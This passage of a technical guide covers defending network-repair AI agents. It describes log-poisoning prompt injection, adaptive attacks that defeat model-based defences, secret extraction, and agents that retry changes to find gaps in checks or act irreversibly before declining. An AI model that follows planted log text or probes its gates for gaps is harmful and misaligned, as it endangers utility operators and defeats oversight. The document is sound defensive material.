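AIOpsShield, the filter Pasquini and colleagues propose against their own attack, automates this search. One program browses the application and lists every address that accepts input. Another puts the marker into each form field, cookie and browser header in turn. It also adds an extra field named after the marker and requests pages that don't exist, because software tends to log errors. AIOpsShield then searches all the logs, measurements and request records for the marker, including versions with different capitalization or in a common encoding.

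A few test requests are not enough, because 100 requests in the attack trials left about 75 tainted records in the social network's telemetry but only five or six in the online shop's. The operator's engineers should also add any entry points that the program missed, since they have the source code and design documents, which an attacker usually lacks.

A utility's list might include its customer website, the mailbox for fault reports, and the login prompt of any router that outsiders can reach. The utility should run the search on a test copy where it can and keep the search away from pump controllers, since an old controller may stop working when it receives unexpected input. It should repeat the search after each software update, because the new version may log something the old one ignored.

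### Step 2: Replace those fields with neutral labels

For each kind of tainted record, AIOpsShield builds a template, a pattern that separates the fixed wording of a log line from the parts that vary. A language model writes the pattern from five copies of the line, each with a different random string in place of the marker. If the pattern doesn't match all five, a program sends it back to the model for another try. This happens before the agent goes into service, so the model that writes the patterns never reads an attacker's text. Pasquini and colleagues still advise having a person check the patterns, because they aren't guaranteed to fit every possible input.

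Once the agent is running, the filter sits between it and the telemetry. Here is an invented line from router A's log, before and after filtering:

```
Before: 08:51:02 router-A login failed: user "purple teapots sing at noon" is not registered
After:  08:51:02 router-A login failed: user "User#12" is not registered
```

The agent still gets the time, the router and the type of error. The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can distinguish one user who failed 300 times from 300 users who failed once each. The original log is unchanged, and engineers can read it in full.

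AIOpsShield replaces the whole field without judging whether the text is malicious. Pandey and Bhujang tested weaker filters that leave much of the text in place. With no defence, planted text misled GPT-4o mini 26.6% of the time on average. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and deleting suspicious phrases as well reduced it to 13.2%. An attacker can reword a phrase to avoid deletion, but rewording doesn't help when AIOpsShield has replaced the whole field.

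### How well AIOpsShield worked

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking service and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues then reran their attacks, which had earlier succeeded in 90% of trials, none succeeded.

The rerun shows that replacing known tainted fields works, but not that the search finds all of them. The programs that found the fields for the filter also delivered the attacks, so the attacks were unlikely to reach a field that the filter didn't cover.

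The filter barely reduced the agent's accuracy. On the 12 genuine problems described earlier, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and an unregistered database user, and an agent can diagnose either without reading anything an outsider wrote. The agent also failed every run on five of the 12 tasks without the filter, so the filter could not have lowered its success rate on those.

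The filter would hinder diagnosis more when the outsider's text it replaces contains the clue. Suppose a billing program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The agent would see crashes linked to User#12, User#31 and User#40, but not the apostrophe in each name. An engineer with the original log might find the cause in a minute.

### What gets past the filter

If the search misses an entry point, text from it reaches the agent unchanged. An outsider's text can also reach the agent unchanged through logs that have no regular structure, because no pattern can reliably separate it from the program's own text. An operator can withhold such logs from the agent, but one of them may describe the fault.

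The filter also doesn't protect against text that arrives by another route. An attacker can install a malicious tool for the agent, tamper with software before the operator receives it, or edit the repair manual, all without needing a public entry point.

Pasquini and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about the filter, but real attackers adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that revised its wording over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before releasing them, which stopped all 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent, a program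 that restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. An adapted attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack, but the study tried only one handmade adaptation.

AIOpsShield also works outside the model, so better wording shouldn't defeat it. An attacker who knew about it would look for a field it doesn't cover. They could also cause real errors on purpose, since the filter hides text that outsiders write but not failures they trigger.

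### Step 3: Label each source, and record its age

Even after outsiders' words are removed, the remaining information may be false. Bilal and colleagues sort what an agent reads by how much the operator can rely on it.

| Label | Examples | How the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Signed configurations, written policy, inventory entries with a named owner | As grounds for a change, after checking |
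| Advisory | Repair manuals, reports on past incidents | To decide what to check next |
| Untrusted | Chat, outside documents, log text that users can influence | To suggest explanations, which the agent must then test |

Tickets are harder to classify. Bilal and colleagues treat them as advisory here, but warn that they may contain ambiguous or adversarial text. An operator can choose the label by checking who can write the ticket. A ticket that only engineers can open is advisory, while one that copies a customer's email is untrusted.

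Software should label data as trusted or untrusted when it arrives, because a model that has read a persuasive log line can't be relied on to judge whether to trust it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that can label each field of a tool's output separately, marking a log line's time as trusted and its username as untrusted. Ordinary code checks these labels before it lets the agent use a tool.

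A text's trust label also has to carry over when an agent rewrites the text. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, because no result can be more trusted than the least trusted material it draws on. *Trident* (2026) applies a similar rule to memory, treating whatever the agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted when a new task begins. These rules would stop a planted diagnosis from becoming a trusted finding when one agent passes it to another.

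They would also stop a repair agent from working if applied strictly, since a single customer's username could make everything after it untrusted. *Trident* avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, which handles only a reference to it. This suits its main example, paying an invoice, because the plan is the same whatever the amount. It may suit fault-finding less well, because an engineer often has to read an error message to know what to do next.

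A label shows who controls a source, but the source can still be wrong. In the example network, the inventory with 12 wrong entries would have been labelled authoritative. Each fact therefore also needs a timestamp, a version and a record of where it came from. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, stores the strength of the evidence for a fact separately from its freshness. If the source of any fact behind an answer has changed since the fact was recorded, the system withholds the answer, which is harder for an agent to ignore than a warning.

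*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) applies an even stricter rule to networks. Its system, EvidenceNet, records which router each observation came from, which command produced it and when. As soon as any configuration command succeeds, EvidenceNet treats all earlier observations as out of date and has to collect them again.

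EvidenceNet was tested on 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, included a substituted record or predated a fault. A check that considered only the content accepted all 27. Code that also checked source and age rejected all 27 and still accepted the nine sound sets.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu gave two language models 24 sets of evidence with visible defects, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 24. A simple program written to find those defects rejected every set, though it would miss any defect that nobody had thought of. The networks were small, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a second model to check dates and sources.

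Evidence can also go out of date between the decision and the repair, particularly if an engineer takes an hour to give approval. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording which facts each decision depends on and rechecking them before acting. Its tests used artificial streams of events, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

### Step 4: Confirm decisive facts from a second source

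A fact is decisive if the repair would do harm if that fact were false. In the plan to move all 40 sites to router B, one decisive fact is that all 40 standby links work. The agent got this from the inventory, so it needs a second source that would not fail for the same reasons.

Suppose the inventory is wrong about 5% of links and a direct test is wrong about 1%. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.05% of links, or 1 in 2,000. But if the second source is a dashboard that copies the inventory, both will be wrong about the same 5% of links, and comparing them won't catch any of the inventory's errors.

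Two agents that read the same data have this weakness too. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad paired a bold agent with a cautious one, but both read the same telemetry, so a false reading may lead them to agree, and then no person is called in.

Krentsel and colleagues built CrossCheck to find independent evidence in a large network. To decide whether a link works, it uses five signals:

- whether the router at each end detects a physical signal (two signals)
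- whether the router at each end receives regular test messages from the other (two signals)
- whether traffic is flowing, according to counters across the network

When the signals disagree, CrossCheck goes with the majority. The signals come from different parts of the routers, so one bug is unlikely to corrupt them all. CrossCheck also runs separately from the software that controls the network, so a fault in that software doesn't disable the check.

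For four weeks, CrossCheck monitored a large cloud provider's network without being able to change anything. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known input error, a bug that doubled the recorded demand for traffic. The existing checks had missed the error, which lasted most of three days before people found it. One real error is weak evidence, but in simulations CrossCheck also detected every case in which a bug removed 5% or more of the recorded demand. It performed worse on small networks, which provide fewer signals to compare.

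The example utility's network is small, and its standby links normally carry little or no traffic, so a working link and a dead one can have similar traffic counts. The utility has to test each standby link by sending packets over it from router B and waiting for the site's router to reply. Of the 40 sites, 28 reply and 12 don't. The agent now has two sources that disagree about 12 links, before anyone has moved a site to its standby link.

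The probe must force packets onto the standby link in both directions. If router B only tries to reach each site, its packets may travel through router A and over the active link, and a site with a dead standby link will still reply. A link that passes a few small packets may also be unable to carry a site's full traffic. Because a link can fail at any time, the utility should probe each one again just before it moves the site.

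An intruder who controls a site's router could defeat even a careful probe by having the router answer it and then discard the real traffic. EvidenceNet has the same weakness, since Zhang, Huang and Qiu assume that routers may be misconfigured but not compromised to give false information.

When the sources disagree, the agent should not make the change. Here it can leave the 12 disputed sites on router A, where they still have some service, and propose moving the other 28. It can also ask an engineer to find out what happened to the 12 links.

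A program should enforce this, because agents are unreliable at stopping themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and everyday tasks. In each pair, the second task differed from the first only in a detail that made it wrong to go ahead, such as two contradictory records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents declined only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions conflicted. Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at declining, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a stronger model will solve this problem.

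Refusing to act also does harm, because the fault continues while the agent waits. An attacker could prolong an outage by filing a false ticket that conflicts with other evidence. An untrusted source should therefore be able to trigger a new probe, but not to block a repair that the probe supports.

### Step 5: Limit what the agent sees

The first four steps improve the agent's information, but the last restricts it because the network map would also help an attacker. CISA and its partners note that such data has "enduring value", unlike a pressure reading, which is out of date within minutes. An attacker who steals the map of the example network would learn that every site depends on two routers.

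The agent's data is most obviously exposed to the company that runs the model. Most agents use a model on a supplier's computers, so each request sends the supplier the log lines, configurations and map data that the agent has gathered. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, warns that logs can reveal machines' names, addresses and connections. It adds that customers may know little about how long a supplier keeps this data, what else the supplier does with it, or which countries it passes through.

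CISA and its partners advise operators to avoid giving sensitive data to models that outsiders host. If that isn't possible, the contract should specify where the data goes, how the supplier encrypts and stores it, and whether the supplier may train models on it. An operator can also keep the data in-house by running a model on its own machines, but it then has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

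Copies also build up inside the operator's systems, in the agent's memory, its activity records and the chat channel where it posts findings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's records contain identifiers, labels and hashes instead of full content, mainly to save space. The exact copy that investigators need can then stay in one well-guarded store. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, so investigators can recompute it to check whether anyone has altered that copy.

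Router configurations can contain passwords and keys, which the operator should remove before the agent reads anything. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker extracted every secret the researchers had given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on.

For the rest, the operator can use substitute names. A program replaces "Hill Street Hospital pumping station" with "Site 17" before the data leaves, and restores the real name in the agent's answer. Addresses need more care, because routers that belong together usually have addresses that begin the same way. *SDLog* (2025), a paper on finding sensitive information in logs, describes a method that gives such addresses substitutes that also begin the same way. Random substitutes would hide more, but the agent could no longer detect a common fault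 in which the two ends of a link have addresses from different ranges.

Substitute names don't hide a network's layout. According to *NetCloak* (2025), modern tools can reconstruct the layout and routes from the network's configurations. *NetCloak* disguises the layout by adding fake routers, and an earlier system, ConfMask, adds fake links and computers. Both are meant for sharing configurations with outsiders such as researchers. They would be a poor fit for a repair agent, which might try to send traffic through a router that doesn't exist.

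Giving the agent only part of the network map is safer. To diagnose a fault at Site 17, it may need only three of the network's 42 routers (the site's own and the two core routers) and the site's two links. But with a partial map, the agent can't see a cause that several sites share, such as a fault in a rented line that carries ten of the links. Models in the Cornetto tests also usually did worse with only part of the network's configurations. The operator can start the agent with a small map and let it request more, up to a limit for each incident.

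Nobody appears to have measured how substitute names affect an agent's accuracy in network diagnosis. The nearest evidence comes from epidemic modelling. *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which quantities in an epidemic model can be worked out from data, using either meaningful names or generic symbols. Generic symbols made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, made two Gemini models less accurate, and hardly affected Claude Opus 5. The effect may depend on the model, so an operator would have to measure it on its own network. On a machine where the real names are safe, the operator can give the agent 50 past incidents twice, once with real names and once with substitutes, and compare the number of correct diagnoses.

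## Checking a proposed change before it runs

Even with clean, cross-checked data, an agent will sometimes propose a harmful change. The next safeguard is to test each change with an independent check, which runs outside the agent and which the agent can't skip.

An operator can build this check in four stages. A program accepts only actions from a fixed list, applies rules that forbid some of them, and computes what the change would do to the network's traffic. It then tries the change on a copy of the network. The first two stages take a fraction of a second, while the last can take hours, so the program should reject a bad proposal as early as possible.

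### A fixed list of actions

An agent with a general command line can type anything, and no filter can anticipate every harmful command. A rule against the word "delete", for example, won't stop a command that overwrites a file with an empty one. Bilal and colleagues therefore advise against broad command-line access by default, and recommend tools that each do one narrow task. In the example network, the agent would fill in a form:

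```
action:    move_site
site:      23
to:        router-B
evidence:  probe 8841, error count 0907
undo:      move_site 23 to router-A
```

The agent proposes a change by filling in a form and choosing an action from a fixed list. An ordinary program checks each field and translates the form into router commands. If the agent asks to move site 41, the program rejects the form because the network has only 40 sites. Text planted in a log could still lead the agent to choose the wrong action, but only from the list.

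The agent doesn't need a router password. Its account can read telemetry and submit forms. A separate program, the executor, holds the router credentials, and its account can change only which link a site prefers. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar division in their review of network automation, in which language models prepare changes and other systems authorise and execute them. The executor should accept only the exact change that passed the checks, so that the agent can't edit it after approval. It should also accept that change for only a few minutes, to reduce the chance that the network has changed since the checks.

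In the design by Lin and colleagues, a program checks that a configuration has the required format and returns any errors to the agent, which tries again. This catches malformed settings, but a correctly formatted change can still be a bad one. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for configuration agents, warns that a network may behave incorrectly even after a device accepts a command.

A short list also prevents the agent from fixing unusual faults. The agent can still draft those repairs for an engineer, and if the same repair keeps proving useful, the operator can add it to the list.

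### Rules that forbid an action

The second stage compares the form with written rules. For the example network, they might include:

- Never change both core routers within the same hour.
- Never change the link that carries the engineers' own access to a router.
- Never switch off logging, or edit these rules.
- Make no changes while a storm warning is in force, unless an engineer approves.

Such rules are quick to run and easy to explain. Zhang and colleagues, who built EvidenceNet, mention general tools for them, including AgentSpec, which enforces rules on an agent's tool use while the agent runs, and SEAgent, which restricts an agent's privileges.

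A rule that applies to each action separately is easy to get around, even by accident. If the agent may move one site but not 40, it can submit 40 single moves. The program therefore has to count recent changes, including those that engineers made.

The checking program should also count rejections and call an engineer after two or three, because an agent that keeps revising a change until it passes is in effect searching for a gap in the checks. Bilal and colleagues list a failed check among the reasons for an agent to stop. They add that their own procedure might never end if the agent could repeat a plan without using up its budget.

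### How a network verifier works

A network verifier computes where traffic would go after a change. Rules can't do this, because the answer depends on how all the routers' settings interact. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, the best-known verifier. Batfish derives the routes from the configuration files, so it can test a change before anyone applies it. Earlier tools either searched those files for known kinds of mistake or analysed the routes of a running network.

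Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe four stages:

1. Batfish translates every router's configuration into a common format, whatever the manufacturer.
2. It adds the state of each link and the routes that outside networks announce. It then simulates the routers exchanging routes until nothing changes, which gives the forwarding table that each router would have.
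3. It tests whether a required property holds for every possible packet.
4. If the property fails, it produces an example packet and traces it to the settings responsible.

In the third stage, Batfish handles packets in large sets because there are too many to test one by one. The source and destination addresses alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. If a router sends everything for one range of addresses to the same link, those packets form a single set, which Batfish follows from router to router. On real networks with thousands of devices, the analysis finishes within minutes.

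The properties it tests are called invariants, because they must hold before and after every change. Four kinds matter most for repairs:

- **Reachability:** The control centre can reach every site, and the replies get back.
- **Isolation:** The server behind the customer website can't reach any pumping station.
- **No loops:** No two routers keep passing the same packet back and forth until it expires.
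- **Spare capacity:** No link has to carry more traffic than it can hold.

Batfish doesn't cover the last of these, because it computes where packets go but not how many there are. That check needs a traffic simulator to combine the computed routes with measured traffic. Suppose each of the 40 sites sends 4 megabits per second and router B's line to the control centre can carry 200. Moving every site to router B would put 160 on that line, which is within its capacity. If traffic doubled during a storm, the same move would put 320 on the line and overload it, so the test should use the heaviest traffic the operator expects.

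Engineers also have to word each invariant precisely. Brown and colleagues note that "set A of hosts should reach set B" has at least four meanings, including that all of A can reach all of B and that some of A can reach some of B. A loose reachability test might pass because a site answers a simple packet, even though a firewall blocks the commands for its pumps.

During an outage, some invariants have already failed. If a severed cable has cut off site 9, a test that every site can reach the control centre will reject every repair to the other 39 sites. The verifier should therefore compare the network before and after the change, and reject any repair that would break an invariant that still holds.

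The order of commands matters too. Suppose a repair removes a site's route through router A and then adds one through router B. The finished configuration is correct, but after the first command the site has no route, so the second command may never reach it. The verifier has to check the state the network would be in after each command.

### The gate, and what its approval means

In Bilal and colleagues' contract, this whole check is a gate, which they write as a function:

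g(action, evidence, policy, invariants) → allow or deny

The action is the completed form, the evidence is what the tools returned, and the policy is the set of rules. The gate should collect decisive evidence itself, because an agent that has accepted a false record would pass it on to the gate.

For example, the utility could check the proposal to move all 40 sites to router B by running the verifier with the inventory, which doesn't show that 12 links are dead, or with link states from live probes.

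| | Using the inventory | Using live link states |
|---|---|---|
| Standby links up | 40 | 28 |
| Sites that can reach the control centre after the move | 40 | 28 |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

With live link states, the verifier might report that a packet from the control centre to site 23 would stop at router B because the link beyond it is down. The verifier would allow the other 28 sites to be moved.

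The verifier calculated correctly both times. A gate is sound if it never allows a change that would violate the invariants in its model. Bilal and colleagues list what soundness doesn't cover:

- **Anything missing from the model:** The verifier can't test the load on a link if it has no traffic figures.
- **Stale evidence:** The false inventory is an example.
- **Defects in the checker:** Its code may not match the rules it is supposed to apply.
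- **Failures in carrying out the change:** A router may accept a command and not apply it.

A gate that denied everything would also be sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a gate useful. An operator needs to measure how often the gate allows harmful changes and how often it blocks good ones. Bilal and colleagues suggest setting a maximum probability that an action violates a rule or invariant, and estimating the actual rate with a separate detection method. If 300 representative changes pass the gate and the separate method finds no violations among them, the true rate is probably below 1%.

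The gate also has to check for other changes in progress. Moving site 23 to router B is safe by itself, but not if an engineer is about to restart router B.

### Where the model differs from the routers

A verifier works from a model of how routers interpret their configurations, and the model can be wrong. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) generated valid configurations and compared the output of several verification tools with the behaviour of real router software. It found multiple bugs in the model of every tool tested.

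Brown and colleagues found that most errors in Batfish's model came from router behaviour that manufacturers don't document, and rarely from differences between software versions. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's announcements with a filter that nobody has defined. The router might accept every announcement or none, and the manual may not specify which. The Batfish team now emulates small networks with deliberately non-standard settings and compares the results with its model every day.

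Verifiers are useful despite these errors. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier called Minesweeper to check four properties of 152 real networks at a large cloud provider. Minesweeper found 120 violations, some potentially serious security holes.

The bigger obstacle may be that verifiers don't support everything a network uses. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using these tools was that they lacked features the operators' networks depend on. A utility with unusual equipment should first check that the verifier supports it, because a verifier that ignores an unfamiliar setting may approve a change that depends on that setting.

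Protogeros and colleagues used language-model agents to add the verifier's missing features. One agent edited the verifier's code, another invented test networks, and a trusted simulator or emulator supplied the correct routes. The agents added three features for about $19 to $42 each, and the finished versions passed every test. In one case the agents first followed the published standard and found out only from failed tests that the reference software compared routes in a different order.

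The three researchers acknowledge that a model that passes every test may still be wrong in other conditions. Speed also varied. On a network of 18 routers, one agent's version couldn't answer a question within 20 minutes, while another's took 0.16 seconds. An operator that used this method to build a gate would also rely on a language model to write the code that checks a language model's changes, so an engineer should review the code and the tests.

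### Verifiers and language-model agents together

An agent can call a verifier while it drafts a repair. The agents in the Cornetto tests did this, and it reduced the damage they caused. The operator can also run the verifier afterwards as a gate. The gate has to run even if the agent has already used the same verifier, and it should include some tests the agent hasn't seen, since an agent can adjust its repair to pass the tests it knows.

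Language models can also help decide what to test. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom. Its agents read an engineer's description of a change, write a test plan, and run the tests with Batfish, traffic simulators and other tools. A person makes the final decision.

Auge and colleagues tested Aether, running on GPT-4o, on eight kinds of change, each in a correct and a faulty version. It blocked 94% of the faulty changes. But only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty, which implies it also blocked roughly half of the correct ones. Many of these false alarms came from tests that needed data the system didn't have. Engineers who see so many false alarms may start to override Aether's decisions by habit.

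Aether did worst on the case most like the example network. In that test, maintenance on a router would shift traffic to a backup path with a hidden fault, and Aether blocked only 60% of the faulty versions. The researchers also replayed two past incidents at a major internet provider on a laboratory network of 25 routers, and Aether rejected the faulty change every time. In one incident, a router had announced a range of addresses that it couldn't fully reach, and half the traffic was lost.

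Because a language model writes Aether's test plan, the plan can omit an important test. An operator can prevent this by setting the critical invariants in advance and letting the agents add tests but never remove any. To handle overlapping changes, Aether tests each change against a timestamped copy of the network's state and requires a new test if another change has since altered the same part of the network.

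### Harmful changes that keep traffic flowing

A verifier that tests only reachability would approve all three harmful repairs in the log-poisoning trials by Pasquini and colleagues. Each repair left the service running but made it easier to attack, so catching them requires different checks.

| Harmful change | Check |
|---|---|
| Install an older software version with a known security hole | A list of approved versions, and the maker's digital signature on the file |
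| Add an untrusted source of software | A list of approved sources that the agent can't edit |
| Weaken a security setting | A security baseline, which lists the required value of each security setting |

The first check needs both a valid signature and a list of approved versions. The signature shows that the manufacturer released the file and that nobody has altered it since. But an old release with a security hole has a valid signature too, so the operator has to remove such versions from the list.

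A list of approved releases can block a legitimate repair. If a new release keeps crashing router A, the best fix may be to return to the previous one, which the operator removed from the list because of a security hole. An engineer could allow the old release temporarily and restrict who can reach the router until a better version is available. The agent shouldn't be able to grant this exception, because an attacker would want the same downgrade.

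A baseline for the example network might require devices to encrypt remote logins, accept them only from the control centre, and keep logging switched on. The operator can automate some of these checks with a verifier. Brown and colleagues found that engineers wanted Batfish to check settings that don't affect where packets go, such as which servers a router gets the time from. Batfish can also compare what a firewall allows before and after a change. If a repair to site 23 would newly allow traffic from the internet, the gate should reject the repair even if every site remains reachable.

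### Physical limits for pumps and valves

A network verifier doesn't model water pressure or motor temperature, so a change that passes all its tests could still contribute to physical damage. Suppose the control centre starts a pump to fill a tank, and a repair then cuts the link before the command to stop arrives. If nothing at the site stops the pump, the tank overflows.

The final limit should therefore be in equipment that the agent can't reach. A float switch wired into the pump's power circuit can stop the pump when the tank is nearly full, whatever commands arrive over the network. A spring-loaded relief valve can open at a set pressure without any computer. A timer in the motor circuit can enforce a rest between starts, because ten starts in a row may overheat the motor even if each is safe on its own.

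A limit in the pump controller's software gives less protection if someone can change it over the network, because an intruder, or an agent with too much access, could raise the limit and then exceed it. Physical devices such as float switches can also fail, so engineers have to test them regularly, and the agent's permissions shouldn't depend on a switch that nobody has tested for years.

### Running the change on an emulated copy

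In the fourth stage, the operator applies the change to an emulated network, in which ordinary computers run the real router software with copies of the real configurations. Emulation avoids many of a verifier's modelling errors. For the example network, the test would start 42 virtual routers, switch off the 12 dead links, apply the agent's change, and then send packets between the control centre and every site.

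Emulation is useful for checking the proposal to replace router A's software, because the new version may interpret an old setting differently. But it can't reproduce a failing cable or a router hardware fault. And if the emulated network is built from the false inventory, the same bad move would pass the test, just as it passed the verifier.

Emulation is also slow because each run tests only one set of conditions. The 40 sites have 80 links between them, so testing the failure of each link takes 80 runs, or nearly seven hours at five minutes a run. Testing every pair takes 3,160 runs. Some verifiers, including Minesweeper, can check many combinations of failures at once, so the two methods work best together. The operator can also test routine actions in advance and, during an outage, emulate only larger changes.

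*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results on agents that test their changes this way. Its agents defended office networks against an intruder rather than repairing faults, but they also had to change a network without breaking it. The emulator ran real firewall and router software on small, medium and large networks. The agents faced four attacks: data theft, ransomware, movement from one machine to another, and smuggling data out through address lookups.

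One agent suggested a defence, and a second turned it into device commands. A third, the critic, reviewed the commands and could request up to five rounds of work. The system then repeated the original attack. A defence counted as successful if fewer of the attack's steps worked and the network passed two connectivity tests. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

| Setup | Attempts | Succeeded | Passed both connectivity tests |
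|---|---|---|---|
| One agent doing every job | 600 | 10.7% | 92.0% |
| Separate agents, critic's advice unused | 599 | 38.6% | 94.3% |
| Separate agents, critic's advice used | 583 | 46.7% | 88.0% |

Splitting the work helped considerably, but even the best setup failed more than half the time. Using the critic's advice stopped more attacks but also broke more connections. About one attempt in eight failed a connectivity test and would have disrupted a live network.

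The results for network changes are the most relevant to repairs. Defences that changed settings on individual computers succeeded 63.3% of the time, but firewall rules and other traffic filters succeeded in only 5.8% of 139 attempts. The commands were usually valid and followed good practice, but the agents had put the rule on the wrong device, placed it after another rule that already allowed the traffic, or missed a device along the path. Repeating the attack revealed misplaced rules, which the critic couldn't detect because it read only the commands.

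An operator can test an agent's proposed repair in the same way, by reproducing the fault on the copy, applying the repair, and checking that the symptom disappears and everything else still works. This test would also catch many useless repairs, which a verifier may approve because they do no harm.

COHORT's connectivity tests only required the compromised computer to reach one internal machine and one website, so a change that cut off a different department could have passed. A utility should test connectivity at all of its physical sites. Frydman and colleagues didn't model heavy traffic or Windows computers, and they assumed that the operator already had an accurate emulated network, which takes work to build and keep current.

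The emulated network has to be isolated from the live one, because a test that reaches the real routers could cause an outage. During a routine run, COHORT exposed a known weakness that could let a program escape its container, the enclosed space it is supposed to run in.

### When the checker fails: Facebook in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours, according to a headline cited in Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). No language model was involved. According to Facebook's post-mortem (2021), somebody issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone.

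Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company hasn't disclosed the command or the bug, and a spokesperson had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool misjudged the command or failed to run properly. A gate that denies every change it can't finish checking would help only in the second case.

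An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. They all did so at once, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked. A verifier would have predicted this only if its model included that safeguard.

The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it. Their normal access failed, and so did the separate network meant for emergencies. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. When the backbone came back, they restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the power supply and caused new crashes.

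Operators often let an agent run read-only commands without any check, which is usually reasonable. But a command belongs on the read-only list only if it cannot change the network, even when the agent intends to use it only for measurement. Giving the agent an account without permission to make changes provides better protection than relying on a command's name.

An operator can look for bugs in its own gate by submitting changes it knows are harmful. In the example network, an engineer could disconnect the executor from the live routers once a week and propose a change that cuts off site 23. If the gate allows the change, the operator should revoke the agent's permission to execute anything until someone finds out why the change passed.

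## Staged rollout and rollback

A change can pass every check and still fail on the live network, because a router can behave differently from the model or a link can go down after the last probe. In a staged rollout, the operator applies the change to a few devices first, then extends it to more devices if the first ones stay healthy or rolls it back if they don't.

### The procedure

Suppose the utility is about to move all 40 sites to router B, and neither the inventory nor any probe has revealed that 12 of the standby links are dead. A staged version of the move might go like this:

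1. **Choose the first sites.** A program outside the agent picks them at random.
2. **Set the stop thresholds.** Before anything changes, the operator writes down what counts as healthy. For example, every moved site must send a reading each minute and lose less than 1% of its packets, and router B's line must stay less than 90% full.
3. **Prepare the way back.** Each site's router saves its current settings, and engineers have already practised restoring them.
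4. **Move the first sites and wait.** If a site breaches a threshold, the rollout stops and the moved sites go back.
5. **Widen.** The operator moves the next group only if every site moved so far is healthy.

The rollback thresholds have to be set before the rollout starts because people under pressure can explain away a bad reading. At Optus, engineers dismissed an alert during the upgrade as a false alarm.

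Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for its customers at more than 200 locations, rolls out changes in a similar way. A change goes to test locations first and then spreads in widening waves (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). Each new wave starts only if errors and delays have stayed within strict limits, and each health check also rechecks the previous stage.

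How long to wait depends on the kind of change. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out new software for this service, but customers expect changes to their own settings to take effect worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft slowed the rollout of those settings changes to about 45 minutes, and it planned to speed it up again once other safeguards were in place. A utility with a failing router can't wait weeks either, so its staged rollout will miss some faults that take a long time to appear.

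### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose k of the N sites would lose contact if moved, and the operator first moves n sites chosen at random. The first stage reveals the fault if it includes at least one of those k sites. The chance of that is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen site is good. In the example, N is 40 and k is 12. If the operator moves two sites, the chance that both are good is 28/40 × 27/39, or 48.5%, so the stage reveals the fault 51.5% of the time.

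| Sites moved first | Chance of revealing the fault | Average number of sites cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 2.4 |

The first stage reveals the fault only by disconnecting real sites. If 30% of all sites are at risk, a first stage of n sites disconnects about 0.3n of them on average.

Moving sites in several small stages does less damage than moving them in one large one. If the utility moves 2 sites, then 6 more, then 12, then the last 20, and stops at the first failure, it cuts off an average of 1.7 sites instead of 12. Ten-minute waits between stages add half an hour to a move that goes well. Moving one site at a time would never cut off more than one, but a full move would take six and a half hours.

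Rare faults are harder to catch. If only one of the 40 sites would fail, a first stage of eight has a 20% chance of including it. The operator should therefore move the sites whose loss would do the most harm last, and test each of their links separately.

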